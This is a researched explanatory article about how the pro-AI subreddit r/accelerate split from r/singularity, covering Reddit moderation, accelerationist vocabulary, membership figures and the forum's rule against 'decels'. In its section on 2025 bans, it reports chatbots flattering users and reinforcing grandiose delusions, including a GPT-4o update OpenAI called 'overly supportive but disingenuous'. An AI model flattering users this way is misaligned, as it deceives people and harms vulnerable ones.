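# How r/accelerate split from r/singularity, and how it grew

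## Reddit, r/singularity and the dispute over the speed of AI

r/accelerate is a forum on the website Reddit for people who want artificial intelligence (AI) to advance quickly, a "pro-artificial intelligence Reddit community" in the words of 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. Its founders set it up as an alternative to r/singularity, an older forum with about four million members, which they thought had filled with pessimists and opponents of AI. The quarrel is about speed: whether people should want powerful AI to arrive sooner, and whether a forum about its arrival should make room for those who do not.

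### How a subreddit works

Reddit (2025) reported 110.4 million daily users for the second quarter of 2025. They post in subreddits, forums that each cover one subject and have names starting with r/. In its early years the site had a main forum and a few subreddits on subjects such as science, politics and gaming. Users have been able to create their own since 2008, according to *Tracing Community Genealogy* (2018), a study of how new subreddits emerge from old ones. It counted more than 30,000 subreddits with over a hundred members by January 2017. Starting a subreddit is free and takes a few minutes. The main hurdle Digital Trends mentions is that the founder's account must be at least 30 days old.

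A subreddit's founder becomes its first moderator. Moderators are unpaid volunteers who write the forum's rules, remove posts that break them and ban users. Reddit (2024) reported to the state of California that moderators do most of this work without the company's involvement. Their rules must not conflict with Reddit's own, and the company may remove a moderator or overturn a decision, but it accepts no obligation to do so. Its User Agreement does not require moderators to allow every point of view, so they can restrict the opinions expressed in a forum as well as its subject.

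Users vote each post and comment up or down, and the votes help to decide what other people see. Reddit's *Content Policy* attributes a subreddit's culture explicitly to the rules that moderators enforce and implicitly to members' votes and discussions. When the membership changes, the votes change with it, even if the moderators leave the rules alone, so enough newcomers can change a forum's prevailing opinion without anyone having decided that it should. Members vote on posts but not on moderators, although Reddit likens its system to a democracy. A member who is regularly outvoted can do little except put up with it or leave.

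TeBlunthuis, Kiene and colleagues (2022), in *No Community Can Do Everything*, note that users frequently create spin-off communities from larger subreddits because it is so easy. They interviewed 20 people who took part in several overlapping subreddits, on subjects from rock climbing to vintage audio, and asked why they did not use just one. The interviewees wanted particular kinds of content, the company of similar people, and the largest possible audience, but a forum that supplied more of one tended to supply less of the others. A very large forum, for example, offers a wide audience but makes it harder to find like-minded people. However, the researchers avoided subreddits about extreme politics, and most of those they chose were about hobbies, so the study explains why communities specialise better than why they split over disagreements.

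A spin-off does not necessarily reduce activity in its parent forum either. *Science, AskScience, and BadScience* (2016), which drew on eight years of Reddit posts and comments, found that users who explored spin-offs generally became relatively more active in the forum they came from. Its authors called the result surprising and left the mechanism for later work. They studied subreddits whose names build on one another, as r/AskScience builds on r/science, so the pattern may not hold for a rival that has a different name and grew out of a grievance against its parent.

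### r/singularity before the split

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when AI exceeds human intelligence and rapidly transforms civilisation. r/singularity's moderators explain the idea in the sidebar, a block of text beside the forum's posts. In the version from late April 2024, they trace the term to the mathematician John von Neumann and credit the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with popularising it. They also describe the "intelligence explosion", in which superintelligent machines design still more capable successors, perhaps very quickly. They cite Vinge's prediction that the singularity will occur before 2030 and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's that it will occur around 2045.

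According to the same text, the forum covers the singularity and related topics such as AI and human enhancement. Its members study the creation of superintelligence, expect it in the near future, and believe that "deliberate action ought to be taken to ensure that the Singularity benefits humanity".

Enthusiasts can read that last clause as a reason to build the technology soon, since the benefits would be enormous, while worriers can read it as a warning. The wording rather favours the worriers, because nobody would need to act deliberately to secure a good outcome if it came by itself. The sidebar takes no position on speed. The four posting rules required posts to be on topic, encouraged discussion, banned self-promotion and asked for respect, so members could welcome superintelligence or dread it without breaking any of them.

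The hope and the alarm also come from the same literature. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), which rejects the idea that a singularity is under way, credits Kurzweil's 2005 forecasts with introducing the idea to intellectuals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others around the online community LessWrong then drew attention to AI alignment, the problem of keeping an AI that surpasses people from turning against them. Outsiders have not usually placed r/singularity in either camp. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), which analysed posts from 11 subreddits, most of them about religion, mental health or AI companions, describes it as a technology forum that discusses speculative questions about the future of humanity.

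r/singularity was small for most of its life. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, a page in a directory of online communities, shows it gaining 5,000 to 8,000 members a year from 2013 to 2018, then 17,000 in 2019, 33,000 in 2020 and 42,000 in 2021. The directory has no figure for 2022, the most important year because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The nearest count is in *The Best AI Subreddits in 2023* (Kev, 2023), an undated guide written soon after the release, which lists r/singularity at 184,000 members.

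*Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reported that the forum had more than 955,000 members by the middle of 2023, a roughly fivefold increase in about half a year. By late April 2024 the sidebar showed 2,264,966 members, a roughly twelvefold increase in less than a year and a half.

Kev's guide is a weak source and the Hive Index's figures are rounded, but the numbers are consistent. The Hive Index lists gains of 1.6 million members in 2023 and 1.8 million in 2024. Adding these to Kev's count gives about 3.6 million, and Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, a page from another directory, later recorded 3.8 million. If these figures are roughly right, only about one member in twenty at the end of 2024 could have joined before ChatGPT. That is a very large turnover for a forum where members' votes decide what people see. But the member count includes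 accounts that never post or have stopped visiting, so the old members' share of the conversation may have been a good deal larger.

Qi and colleagues searched Reddit for AI-related keywords and collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, posted between ChatGPT's release and 8 June 2023. r/singularity supplied 6,797 of them, a fifth of the total and nearly three times as many as r/technology, the next largest source. A student project, *Exploratory Data Analysis*, later counted about 1.17 million comments in r/singularity from June 2023 to July 2024, or about 2,700 a day, compared with 1.75 million in r/ChatGPT.

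### Accelerationists, decels and doomers

In this dispute, an accelerationist is someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible. The word has an older use in philosophy, for theories about intensifying capitalism to transform society.

The newer sense spread from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement announced in May 2022 by the pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, it won the support of technology investors such as Marc Andreessen and defined itself largely by its opponents, chiefly the field of AI safety, which studies the risks of developing AI too quickly. Its founders nonetheless said they supported efforts to align AI with human welfare but objected to fear as the main guide to innovation.

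In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", which leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed. r/singularity was gaining hundreds of thousands of members in the same months, as the speed of AI was becoming a public controversy.

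"Decel" is short for decelerationist. According to The New Atlantis, e/acc supporters use the word for anyone with a passive, overly cautious attitude to the future, and comfortable employees of large technology companies are a favourite target. In arguments about AI it usually means, more narrowly, someone who wants the technology slowed or stopped. "Doomer" once referred mainly to pessimists about problems such as climate change and overpopulation. Applied to AI, it means someone who expects the technology to end in catastrophe. *Data Science at the Singularity* uses it for the most vocal worriers, who fear a "hard takeoff", a jump in AI's abilities so sudden that disaster arrives before anyone understands what is happening.

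"Doomer" and "decel" are mostly hostile names, and people often use them interchangeably, but a doomer expects AI to cause a catastrophe, while a decel wants AI development to slow down. Someone can expect catastrophe but think it hopeless to try to slow AI down, or want a slowdown to protect jobs without expecting catastrophe.

### What "anti-AI" can mean

The label "anti-AI" is looser still. It runs together three attitudes that have little in common except that they annoy enthusiasts.

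One is the fear that AI will become too powerful. People with this fear generally accept the forecast in r/singularity's sidebar. They think superintelligence is possible, perhaps near, and want more caution for that reason. They disagree with accelerationists about what to do and how likely things are to go wrong.

Doubting that AI works well is almost the opposite of fearing it. A sceptic thinks the forecast is wrong, or that the products are much worse than their makers claim. Qi and colleagues quote a commenter who allowed that GPT-4 could relay information well but distinguished this from understanding it. Such a person has no particular reason to fear a superintelligence, so it is wrong to call him a doomer.

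Other people object to what AI does to jobs, art or energy use. This objection doesn't depend on any opinion about superintelligence, or much of one about quality, since an illustrator can lose commissions to a mediocre system if it is cheap enough. In late April 2024 a poster in r/singularity asked whether a start-up's plan to pay royalties for AI-generated images would stop "luddites" from being angry about AI art. (The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s.) Royalties might satisfy some artists, but they would not address the fear of extinction or the complaint that the pictures are bad.

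Many people hold more than one of these views. A translator may think machine translation is poor and still expect to lose work to it. But people hold one view without the others often enough that forum users sort subreddits by them. In a 2023 thread, *Reasonable sub for talking about the merits of AI x-risk arguments?*, a commenter on r/SneerClub, a forum hostile to Yudkowsky's circle, judged r/singularity and r/Futurology "at least moderately skeptical" of doomerism but inclined to believe the hype about AI. The commenter thought r/ControlProblem accepted doomerism almost entirely, and expected r/MachineLearning to have little patience with doomerism or hype. This is one anonymous person's impression, but it suggests that in the spring of 2023 a hostile observer could still see r/singularity as a forum of believers.

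The distinction also limits what can be learned from measuring a forum's mood. Qi and colleagues had an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, sort comments from across Reddit into positive, neutral and negative. On a sample of 200 comments that two researchers had labelled by hand, the model scored 0.7 on a scale of accuracy where 1 is perfect, which is decent but leaves many errors. Comments about jobs, art and machine consciousness were more often negative than positive, while comments about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, leaned positive. The negative category combined distrust of current AI, apprehension about its future, and worries about job replacement, security and privacy. A forum could therefore become more negative by this measure while its members grew less afraid of superintelligence, if the newcomers thought the whole thing was overblown.

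## Why r/accelerate was founded, and whether r/singularity had changed

There is no reliable record of when r/accelerate was founded or who founded it. The Latin Times (2025) gives a reason for the founding but no date or name, and no press account seems to quote the forum's first announcements. The forum was running by about May 2025, when one of its moderators announced bans on more than 100 users with delusions about AI, according to 404 Media.

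It is unclear whether the present community created r/accelerate or took over a disused forum. Reddit's creation date for the forum would not settle this, because it would show only when someone first registered the name, and Reddit lets users take over forums whose moderators have abandoned them. "Accelerate" is an ordinary word, so someone could have registered it years earlier for a forum on another subject.

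The founders of r/accelerate were complaining that r/singularity had changed. If they set up r/accelerate in early 2024, they cannot have been reacting to anything that happened in r/singularity late that year.

### The complaint

According to the Latin Times, the founders wanted a forum in favour of AI and the singularity, as an alternative to "more skeptical tech forums" such as r/singularity and r/futurology. r/futurology is a general forum about the future and isn't dedicated to the singularity. So the founders were unhappy with technology forums in general, and a problem specific to r/singularity, such as a lax moderator, would explain only part of their complaint.

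A blunter statement probably comes from r/accelerate itself. Notifier lists forums similar to r/singularity, with their descriptions but not their names. One description, for a forum with 30,911 members, begins "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs aren't welcome!" and goes on to "Techno-Accelerationist (Tech-Acc), Singularitarian & AI Maximalist Epistemic Community". (A singularitarian believes that the singularity is coming and welcomes it.) The description fits press reports about r/accelerate, but the match is inferred from the wording.

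The same directory lists a forum with 125 members that bars "decels or neutrals" and is presented as an alternative to r/singularity, r/technology, r/futurology and r/artificial. This entry has no name either. It resembles the Latin Times' summary and could be r/accelerate's founding statement, but it could also belong to an imitator, which would mean that at least one other small group had the same grievance.

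The description does not make clear which opponents of AI the founders had in mind. "Luddites" suggests people who worry about jobs and art, and "Decels" mostly suggests those who fear AI's power, but "Anti-AIs" could be anyone. The description has no label for people who merely doubt that AI works well, although "skeptical", the Latin Times' word for the older forums, describes them best. The newspaper may have meant only "unenthusiastic".

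The difference affects what would count as evidence for the complaint, because evidence of one change is not evidence of the other. If r/singularity's members had grown more afraid of superintelligence, they would have been taking the forum's subject more seriously than before, whereas if they had come to think that chatbots were a fad, they would have been losing interest in it. Either change could annoy an accelerationist.

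### What outsiders noticed

The r/SneerClub commenter who in spring 2023 found r/singularity "at least moderately skeptical" of doomerism also reported, in *Reasonable sub for talking about the merits of AI x-risk arguments?*, that talk of doom got a mixed response there. The commenter added that members discussed more mundane questions of AI ethics and safety too. So some members of r/singularity were worried about AI even then, though their views do not seem to have dominated.

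In January 2025, a LessWrong commenter called Convolutions wrote that r/singularity had become "much more safety-pilled compared to six months ago", meaning that it took the dangers of AI more seriously. Convolutions was pleased, and thought that even traditionally very accelerationist communities were becoming less so.

These remarks support the founders' complaint as far as it concerned fear of AI. Convolutions welcomed the change and so, unlike the founders, had no grievance to exaggerate. That gives the remark some weight, though people also tend to see what they hope to see. The two commenters were strangers with different standards, writing more than a year and a half apart, and neither counted anything. Convolutions' LessWrong profile shows only three comments, so there is little to judge the observer by. Neither remark shows whether r/singularity had filled with people who disliked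 AI art or thought the technology overrated.

Convolutions was replying to *Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods*, a LessWrong post by just_browsing. Woods posts memes about the dangers of AI in many subreddits. just_browsing agreed that the dangers were real but found the memes unfunny and thought they made doubters look stupid. In the discussion, just_browsing wrote that the AI subreddits she had listed felt different from how they had six or more months earlier and were growing more alike, partly because of prolific users such as Woods.

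She also explained why she could not prove it. Reddit's "hot" page shows the posts that are currently popular in a forum, and she knew of no way to see how it looked on a given day in the past. Old scores are no substitute, because the voters change. If half of a forum's members dislike safety memes and gradually leave, the memes will score better than they used to, even if nobody has changed their mind.

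A LessWrong user called seed, who liked the memes, objected that just_browsing was relying on her feelings and could have run a survey. seed did not subscribe to the subreddits and had no opinion on their mood. The two disagreed about nearly everything, but neither had any data, and seed thought it would be good if someone collected some.

### What researchers have measured

No published count seems to track opinion in r/singularity over time. The closest is a course project, *Conclusion and Recommendations*, which analysed about 68 million posts and comments from 15 subreddits between June 2023 and July 2024. It classified the emotions in writing by the most active one per cent of users. Nearly every forum was overwhelmingly neutral, but r/singularity, r/Futurology and the politics forum r/neoliberal showed more fear, sadness and anger than the technical forums. The project attributed this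 to economic, political and existential anxieties about AI.

This finding covers a single period, so it cannot show whether r/singularity had been calmer before. The students also warned that such software handles sarcasm and memes poorly, and both are common on Reddit. Still, the result suggests that r/singularity was not a contented place in 2023 and 2024.

Studies of Reddit as a whole cover longer periods, but their findings conflict. Raghupathi, Ren and Kulkarni scored 28,819 comments about AI, written between March 2015 and May 2024, by how positive or negative their words were. The average fell from +0.320 in 2015 to +0.053 in 2024, on a scale from −1 to +1. After ChatGPT's release, the share of negative comments rose from 31.9 to 35.1 per cent. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggested that direct experience of powerful AI made people more worried about it.

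Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* covers more than 230,000 posts written in 39 AI-related subreddits between November 2022 and June 2025. About 31 per cent expressed trust in generative AI and 26 per cent distrust, while most of the rest expressed neither. The shares changed around product launches, and distrust rose around an OpenAI event in late 2023, but trust remained somewhat more common.

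The two results can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. Raghupathi and colleagues measured the tone of comments about AI in general, and the main concerns they found were facial recognition, algorithmic bias, AI ethics and misinformation. The Drexel team examined whether people on AI forums thought the tools were reliable, competent and honest. Someone can trust ChatGPT to write a cover letter and still be frightened of what its successors will do, so the Drexel figures could have stayed the same while r/singularity became much more "safety-pilled". The Raghupathi study ended in May 2024, probably too early to capture the change that Convolutions noticed.

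The founders' complaint is plausible but will remain unproven until someone tests it properly, which would not be very difficult. A researcher could sample a few hundred archived r/singularity comments from each month since 2022, label each one for fear, doubt, objections to AI's social effects and enthusiasm, and separate long-standing accounts from new ones.

### Three explanations for a change

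If r/singularity did change, the most obvious cause is the many people who joined after ChatGPT's release and far outnumbered the old members by the end of 2024. The Drexel team found distrust more often in posts by members of the general public, and trust more often in posts by software developers, academics and technology professionals. If the newcomers were more like the general public than the old members were, the forum would have become more distrustful even if no one had changed their mind.

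The timing fits dilution less well. r/singularity had already grown about fivefold by the middle of 2023, around the time the r/SneerClub commenter still thought it sceptical of doom. It kept growing fast through 2024 but slowed sharply in 2025, for which The Hive Index lists only 342,000 new members. Dilution from this growth should have changed the forum steadily over two years, but Convolutions described a marked change within six months. People who join a forum about the singularity are also not a random sample of the public. The University of Rochester, summarising the study by Qi and colleagues, reported that technology forums, including r/singularity, were more divided over AI than the general public in the months after ChatGPT's release. Some of the quarrelling may therefore have begun within the forum rather than come from the wider public.

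Another possibility is that safety advocates posted more. This would be consistent with a fast change, and it would explain why just_browsing thought several forums were becoming alike. The course project found that the most active one per cent of users shaped the discussion of AI on Reddit, and that some of them moved between several forums. But other people have to vote a post up, so prolific posting better explains why members of r/singularity saw more about the dangers of AI than why they liked it. It doesn't explain an increase in complaints about jobs or bad products.

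The third possible explanation, a general souring of opinion, would also cover r/futurology, but the evidence for it is modest. The share of negative comments rose from 31.9 to 35.1 per cent, or about three more in every hundred, which a regular reader would hardly notice. The Drexel study also found no lasting shift towards distrust.

Newcomers are probably the main cause of any long-term change, because there were so many of them. Safety advocates are a better explanation for a sudden change in the second half of 2024. The split itself may also have caused part of what Convolutions noticed, because enthusiasts who move to r/accelerate and stop posting in r/singularity leave it more cautious. Without r/accelerate's founding date, it is impossible to say how large a part.

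### The case for letting critics in

r/singularity's posting rules, as they stood in April 2024, had nothing against pessimists. Convolutions gave one reason to be glad of a mixed membership. Accelerationists and people worried about safety were beginning to come together, and quarrels over small differences would only divide them again.

The forum's sidebar suggests a stronger argument. Members are supposed to believe that deliberate action is needed for the singularity to benefit humanity. They can hardly decide what to do without hearing from people who expect things to go wrong, and some of those people will favor slowing down.

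Critics are also useful to anyone who wants to know how fast AI is advancing. The Lurk Report's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, a newsletter from May 2026, described Reddit users trying to decide whether a mathematical result obtained with a model's help should change their forecasts. It said that companies pick flattering demonstrations, that benchmarks can be gamed, and that nobody agrees on which experts to believe. When the evidence is this hard to judge, a hostile reader who checks the details helps the enthusiasts. The newsletter also accused sceptics of moving the goalposts, so a forum that admits critics will get a lot of bad criticism too.

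### How the rule against decels works

r/accelerate's founders dealt with the problem by restricting who may take part. If the description in Notifier's directory is theirs, the forum turns away "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs" and excludes people for what they advocate.

Suppose a user posts an argument for a six-month pause in AI development. Another member may report it, or a moderator may come across it. The moderator then decides whether it breaks the rule, since Reddit's staff, known as admins, handle site-wide rules. A moderator who finds a breach can remove the post, ban the user or do both. A banned user can still read r/accelerate but can't post or comment there, and an appeal goes to the same team of moderators.

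Nobody outside the forum knows how often the moderators exclude decels. 404 Media reported about 100 bans, but those were for delusions. They still show that the moderators were willing to ban many people and, by their own account, to do so quietly.

Read narrowly, the rule allows plenty of disagreement. A member could argue that superintelligence is thirty years away, that a new model is a disappointment or that one company's approach is a dead end, because none of these is a demand to slow down. Even a doomer might be admitted if he thought catastrophe likely but a slowdown hopeless. More ordinary views are harder to classify. A member who wants a laboratory to spend another month testing a model before releasing it is asking for a delay, which makes him, in a small way, a decel. An illustrator who uses AI every day but wants to be paid for the pictures it was trained on might be "anti-AI"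 to one moderator and not to another. The labels are loose enough that what the forum allows depends on the moderators' judgement.

### The defence and the echo-chamber objection

The best argument for the rule is that Reddit's voting system lets a majority push a minority's posts out of view, however politely everyone behaves. If the founders were right that opponents of AI were becoming the majority elsewhere, they would also have become the majority in another open forum as soon as it grew popular. Moderators cannot control how members vote, so the rule controls who takes part.

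The description's phrase "epistemic community" suggests a further defence of excluding people. Political scientists use the phrase for a network of experts who share enough assumptions to work on a problem together. People who already agree that AI should advance quickly can discuss how it might do so without defending the premise to each new arrival. Those they exclude lose little, because r/singularity is still open to them. Reddit's policy asks users to follow the rules of the forums they take part in and not to interfere in others, which gives this view some support.

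The usual objection is that such a forum becomes an echo chamber. A caustic wiki article about Reddit, hosted by EncycloReader, describes how moderators in the site's nastier communities remove opposing posts and ban the people who wrote them until only one opinion is left. The article is a weak source and is not about r/accelerate, but r/accelerate's rule is designed to work the same way.

Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* criticises the e/acc movement more pointedly. It argues that people who believe technological progress is inevitable come to regard debate as futile and scepticism as heresy, much as some Marxists did when they thought revolution was certain. It also describes calling critics "decels" as a way to avoid answering them. The charge of authoritarianism seems excessive for a forum that people can easily leave, but the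 criticism of the label is harder to dismiss. "Decel" describes what a person wants, so using it doesn't answer a claim about what AI will do, and a moderator who bans someone for being a decel may remove a sound factual argument along with the unwelcome proposal.

Many members probably read the opposing arguments on other forums, as the founders could point out. But a member who begins to have doubts has to guess how much doubt he can express before a moderator takes him for a decel, and it is safest to keep quiet. The others would then see more agreement in r/accelerate than there is, even if the moderators banned no one.

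## How r/accelerate grew, and how it compares with r/singularity

r/accelerate probably had about 31,000 members at the start of 2026, when r/singularity had 3.8 million. There seems to be no other published count of r/accelerate, so nobody outside Reddit can say how fast it grew.

Even that figure depends on a guess that r/accelerate is the unnamed forum in Notifier's list that bars "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs". The other candidate, which bars "decels or neutrals", had 125 members. The larger forum is the better match because r/accelerate's moderators had banned more than 100 people for delusions by about May 2025, and a forum of 125 members is unlikely to have attracted that many.

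r/singularity's record is fuller. The Hive Index's *6 AI Tools communities on Reddit* gives a count from the summer of 2026, and the same directory's page on r/singularity gives one from the autumn.

| Date | r/singularity | r/accelerate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2023 | 184,000 | no count | Kev's guide |
| Middle of 2023 | more than 955,000 | no count | Qi and colleagues |
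| Late April 2024 | 2,264,966 | no count | r/singularity's sidebar |
| By 9 January 2026 | 3,809,357 | 30,911 (probable match) | Notifier |
| By August 2026 | about 3.9 million | no count | The Hive Index |
| By 30 November 2026 | about 4.0 million | no count | The Hive Index |

Notifier does not date its counts, but figures from The Hive Index narrow the range of possible dates. They put r/singularity at about 4.0 million members in late November 2026, up 240,000 from a year earlier. Since a total that rounds to 4.0 million could be at most 4.05 million, the forum had no more than 3.81 million members a year earlier. It therefore probably reached Notifier's figure in December 2025 or early January 2026. The count of 30,911 could be older if Notifier updates each forum separately.

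If the two counts belong together, r/singularity had 123 times as many members as r/accelerate. But r/accelerate looks successful compared with other forums on similar subjects. Of the 20 that Notifier lists, ten have fewer than ten members, and only a transhumanism forum, with 97,789, is larger than the one that is probably r/accelerate.

### What a member count hides

A member count includes people who have stopped visiting a forum and leaves out people who read or post there without subscribing. Reddit gave similar reasons for removing the count from subreddits' pages in September 2025. Tubefilter's *Reddit is revamping its metrics to emphasize content creation* reports that the company said the count often measured a forum's age rather than its current activity.

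Two weekly figures replaced it. Visitors is the number of different people who came to the forum in the past seven days, based on a rolling 28-day average. Contributions is the number of posts and comments from the past seven days that nobody has removed.

The old member count, which put r/singularity ahead of r/accelerate by 123 to one, probably overstates the gap in activity, though by an unknown amount. About 3.4 million people joined r/singularity in 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT was new, and many of them may not have visited since. r/accelerate's members probably joined more recently, so a smaller share of them are likely to have stopped visiting.

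The new figures also have flaws. The visitor count includes people who come to mock the forum and banned users who still read it. The contribution count excludes posts and comments that moderators remove, so a strict forum looks less active than one that removes nothing, even if people write just as much in both. This matters for r/accelerate because its moderators remove posts for the opinions they express.

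The change also means that earlier and later figures can't be compared, because nobody can convert member counts into visitor counts. Directories still publish member counts, but readers can no longer check them against the subreddit's own page. The Hive Index credits its growth data, which run to November 2026, to GummySearch, a tool for analysing Reddit. But GummySearch closed on 30 November 2025, according to the marketing blog Create and Grow. Either GummySearch did not close completely or the Hive Index now gets its numbers elsewhere.

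No one seems to have published Visitors or Contributions for either forum. The closest baseline is the student project's count of comments in r/singularity in 2023 and 2024, which averages roughly 19,000 a week, excluding posts. There is no comparable count for r/accelerate. Both forums' pages show the current figures, and recording them every week would soon produce a better record than any that exists now.

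### Whether AI releases brought in members

r/singularity grew greatly just after ChatGPT's release, but later releases fit less well with the idea that AI forums grow when companies release impressive models.

| Year | Members r/singularity gained | Some of the main releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.8 million | Anthropic's Claude 3 (4 March), OpenAI's GPT-4o (13 May) and o1-preview (12 September) |
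| 2025 | 342,000 | DeepSeek's R1 (20 January), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Anthropic's Claude 4 (22 May), OpenAI's GPT-5 (7 August), Google's Gemini 3 (18 November) |

r/singularity gained about four-fifths fewer members in 2025 than in 2024, even though there were at least as many important releases and the models were more capable. Perhaps most of the people who would ever join had already done so. Reddit also recommends forums to new users, and a change in those recommendations could add or remove hundreds of thousands of members regardless of what AI companies release.

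According to The Hive Index, r/singularity gained between 14,000 and 22,000 members every month from December 2025 to November 2026, except in September, when it gained 39,000. A new model might explain the September increase, but so might a news story or a single widely shared post.

A researcher would need daily membership counts to show that releases drove growth. Membership would have to rise faster in the days after a release than in the days before it, and this would have to happen after most releases, not just one or two. The researcher would also need to check forums unrelated to AI, in case all of Reddit was growing that week. Monthly totals for r/singularity are too infrequent for this test, and the single count for r/accelerate doesn't show when its membership rose.

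A disappointing model launch could bring r/accelerate as many new members as a good one. Sceptics in the larger forums will criticise the model at length, and enthusiasts may go to r/accelerate to get away from them.

### The bans of 2025

The best evidence that a chatbot affected r/accelerate comes from its moderators' bans. In about May 2025, a moderator announced that the team had been quietly banning users who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. The team had banned "over 100" users for this reason and had seen an "uptick" that month, 404 Media reported.

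Many of these users said they had unlocked "spiritual truths" or developed "recursive AI", according to the Latin Times. Some linked to GitHub, a code-sharing site, where they had posted what a moderator described as pages of rambling instructions that made a chatbot behave like a god. The moderator's description comes from a passage quoted by Corgana, who shared the 404 Media article on Lemmy, a Reddit-like network of forums.

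The moderators blamed the chatbots as well as the users. One called large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for excessive flattery) and said they reinforced unstable and narcissistic personalities. For example, a chatbot's praise for a grand theory might encourage a user to make it grander, and the chatbot might keep praising it after a friend would probably have objected.

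OpenAI had admitted that an update made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous" because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, the Latin Times reported. But OpenAI withdrew the update at the end of April, before the uptick the moderators reported. The update may have started some delusions that continued after it was withdrawn, but it cannot easily explain new ones.

The forum called these users "Neural Howlround" posters, after a self-published paper that no experts had reviewed. Its author, Drake, had reached the length limit of a ChatGPT conversation and fed the transcript into a new one as a standing instruction. In one case ChatGPT slowed down or froze, and in another it related every subject to the earlier conversation. The paper described a software fault, but the forum used the name for something that happens to people.

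The figure of 100 is a count of bans, not of people with a mental illness. Moderators decided each case from what someone had posted, and they did not claim to be able to tell whether a poster was joking or writing fiction, as some may have been. Their policy was to ban such users without engaging with them "because we're not qualified and it never goes well", in the words Corgana quotes. They also guessed, from what they saw on Reddit and without any count, that chatbots were convincing at least tens of thousands of people of such things.

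The quiet bans spared the moderators arguments they expected to lose, but were harder on the banned users. These users tended to be angrier than others because, as a moderator put it, they did not understand why they had been banned. They may well go back to the chatbot, which will agree with them.

These people could be thrown out of r/accelerate without being decels. Most of them presumably thought more highly of AI than the ordinary member did. The moderators also made a serious criticism of the technology, that it was harming vulnerable people, which might have passed for anti-AI if an outsider had said it. The criticism still fit the forum's outlook because the remedy was better models, which didn't require slower development. One moderator expected the problem to stop once companies noticed it, tested their models for it and fixed them.

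Others on Lemmy were less impressed. One doubted that companies would cut off their most devoted users. Corgana found it telling that even extreme devotees of chatbots had noticed the problem, but another commenter replied that the devotees had noticed only people with worse symptoms than their own and had not questioned their own delusions.

That reply is too harsh. Expecting someone to build a superintelligence in the next few years is a forecast, which may be right or wrong. Moderators can usually tell it apart from the belief that a chatbot is already a god, which is a different kind of claim. Still, a forum that tells its members to expect godlike machines soon will attract some people who think they have found one, and its moderators will have to keep turning them away.

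### Whether a split drains the parent forum

r/accelerate is too small to have emptied r/singularity. Even if all 30,911 members had left the older forum to join it, r/singularity would have replaced them eleven times over in 2025 alone. Many of them probably did not leave, since a Reddit user can belong to both. The loss could matter more if the people who moved were those who wrote the most. A few thousand prolific enthusiasts might make up a large part of r/singularity's conversation while hardly affecting its member count.

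In *Science, AskScience, and BadScience*, Jack Hessel, Chenhao Tan and Lillian Lee looked for this sort of loss in pairs of subreddits with related names, such as r/atheism and r/TrueAtheism. They counted the newer forum as a spin-off if it had the longer name and more than ten of its first 100 participants had been active in the older one during the previous 30 days.

They then identified "explorers", people who had posted or commented at least five times in the older forum in the 30 days before they first tried the spin-off. They matched each explorer with someone who had been about as active in the older forum at about the same time but never took part in the spin-off, and compared how many in each group became more active in the older forum over the next 30 days. The matching kept the comparison fair, because people who post a lot are more likely to try new forums anyway.

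The explorers generally became relatively more active in the original forum. The difference was about ten percentage points for spin-offs devoted to doing something, such as mining Bitcoin rather than discussing it. It was slightly negative for local spin-offs and clearly negative for sexually explicit ones. The most relevant spin-offs here are those with "true" in their names, which implies that the original has gone wrong. People who tried those also became relatively more active in the original.

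So a person can look for something better without giving up on the old forum. But the study does not show that trying a spin-off makes anyone more active. Growing interest in a subject may lead someone both to explore a new forum and to post more in the old one. Thirty days is also short enough that a disillusioned member of r/singularity might spend the whole time arguing in both forums before giving up on the older one, and the researchers would have recorded him as loyal.

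The study covers little about splits caused by disagreement. It mentions r/Politic, which users founded because they disliked the rules of r/politics, but gives no separate result for it. The researchers left such splits for later work, giving the example of a karate club that broke in two after a dispute, which the anthropologist Wayne Zachary described in 1977.

They also found that the newer forum in a pair was typically 13.5 per cent as active as the older one, counting posts and comments from the newer one's founding onwards, though about a quarter of the newer forums were busier than the older. r/accelerate has 0.8 per cent as many members as r/singularity, so its average member would need to write about 17 times as much as r/singularity's to reach the typical level. Many of r/singularity's members may be inactive, which makes such a gap more plausible, but only activity figures could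 show whether it exists.

It is not certain that r/accelerate's early members came from r/singularity. Tan's *Tracing Community Genealogy* describes a method that could test this. For each new subreddit, Tan looked up where the first 100 people to post had been posting in the month before. If 30 of them had posted in an older subreddit, it counted as a parent with a weight of 0.3. A typical new subreddit had about 180 parents, and only about a tenth of its first 100 members had posted in the largest one. r/AskThe_Donald, where people put questions to supporters of Donald Trump, drew a much larger share of its early members from one parent, r/The_Donald.

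If 40 of r/accelerate's first 100 posters came from r/singularity, the founders' account of a breakaway would look sound, but if only five did, the forum would look more like a gathering of enthusiasts from across Reddit. The same search would help to date the forum, because a sudden run of posts after a long silence would show when the present community arrived.

Tan also found that new forums with a strong parent were more likely to grow, and that those whose first members had no recent history on Reddit were less likely to. He could predict with 70.8 per cent accuracy whether a forum would pass the median size, using only the timing of its founding and first posts. Adding information about its parents and new users raised this modestly, to 72.3 per cent.

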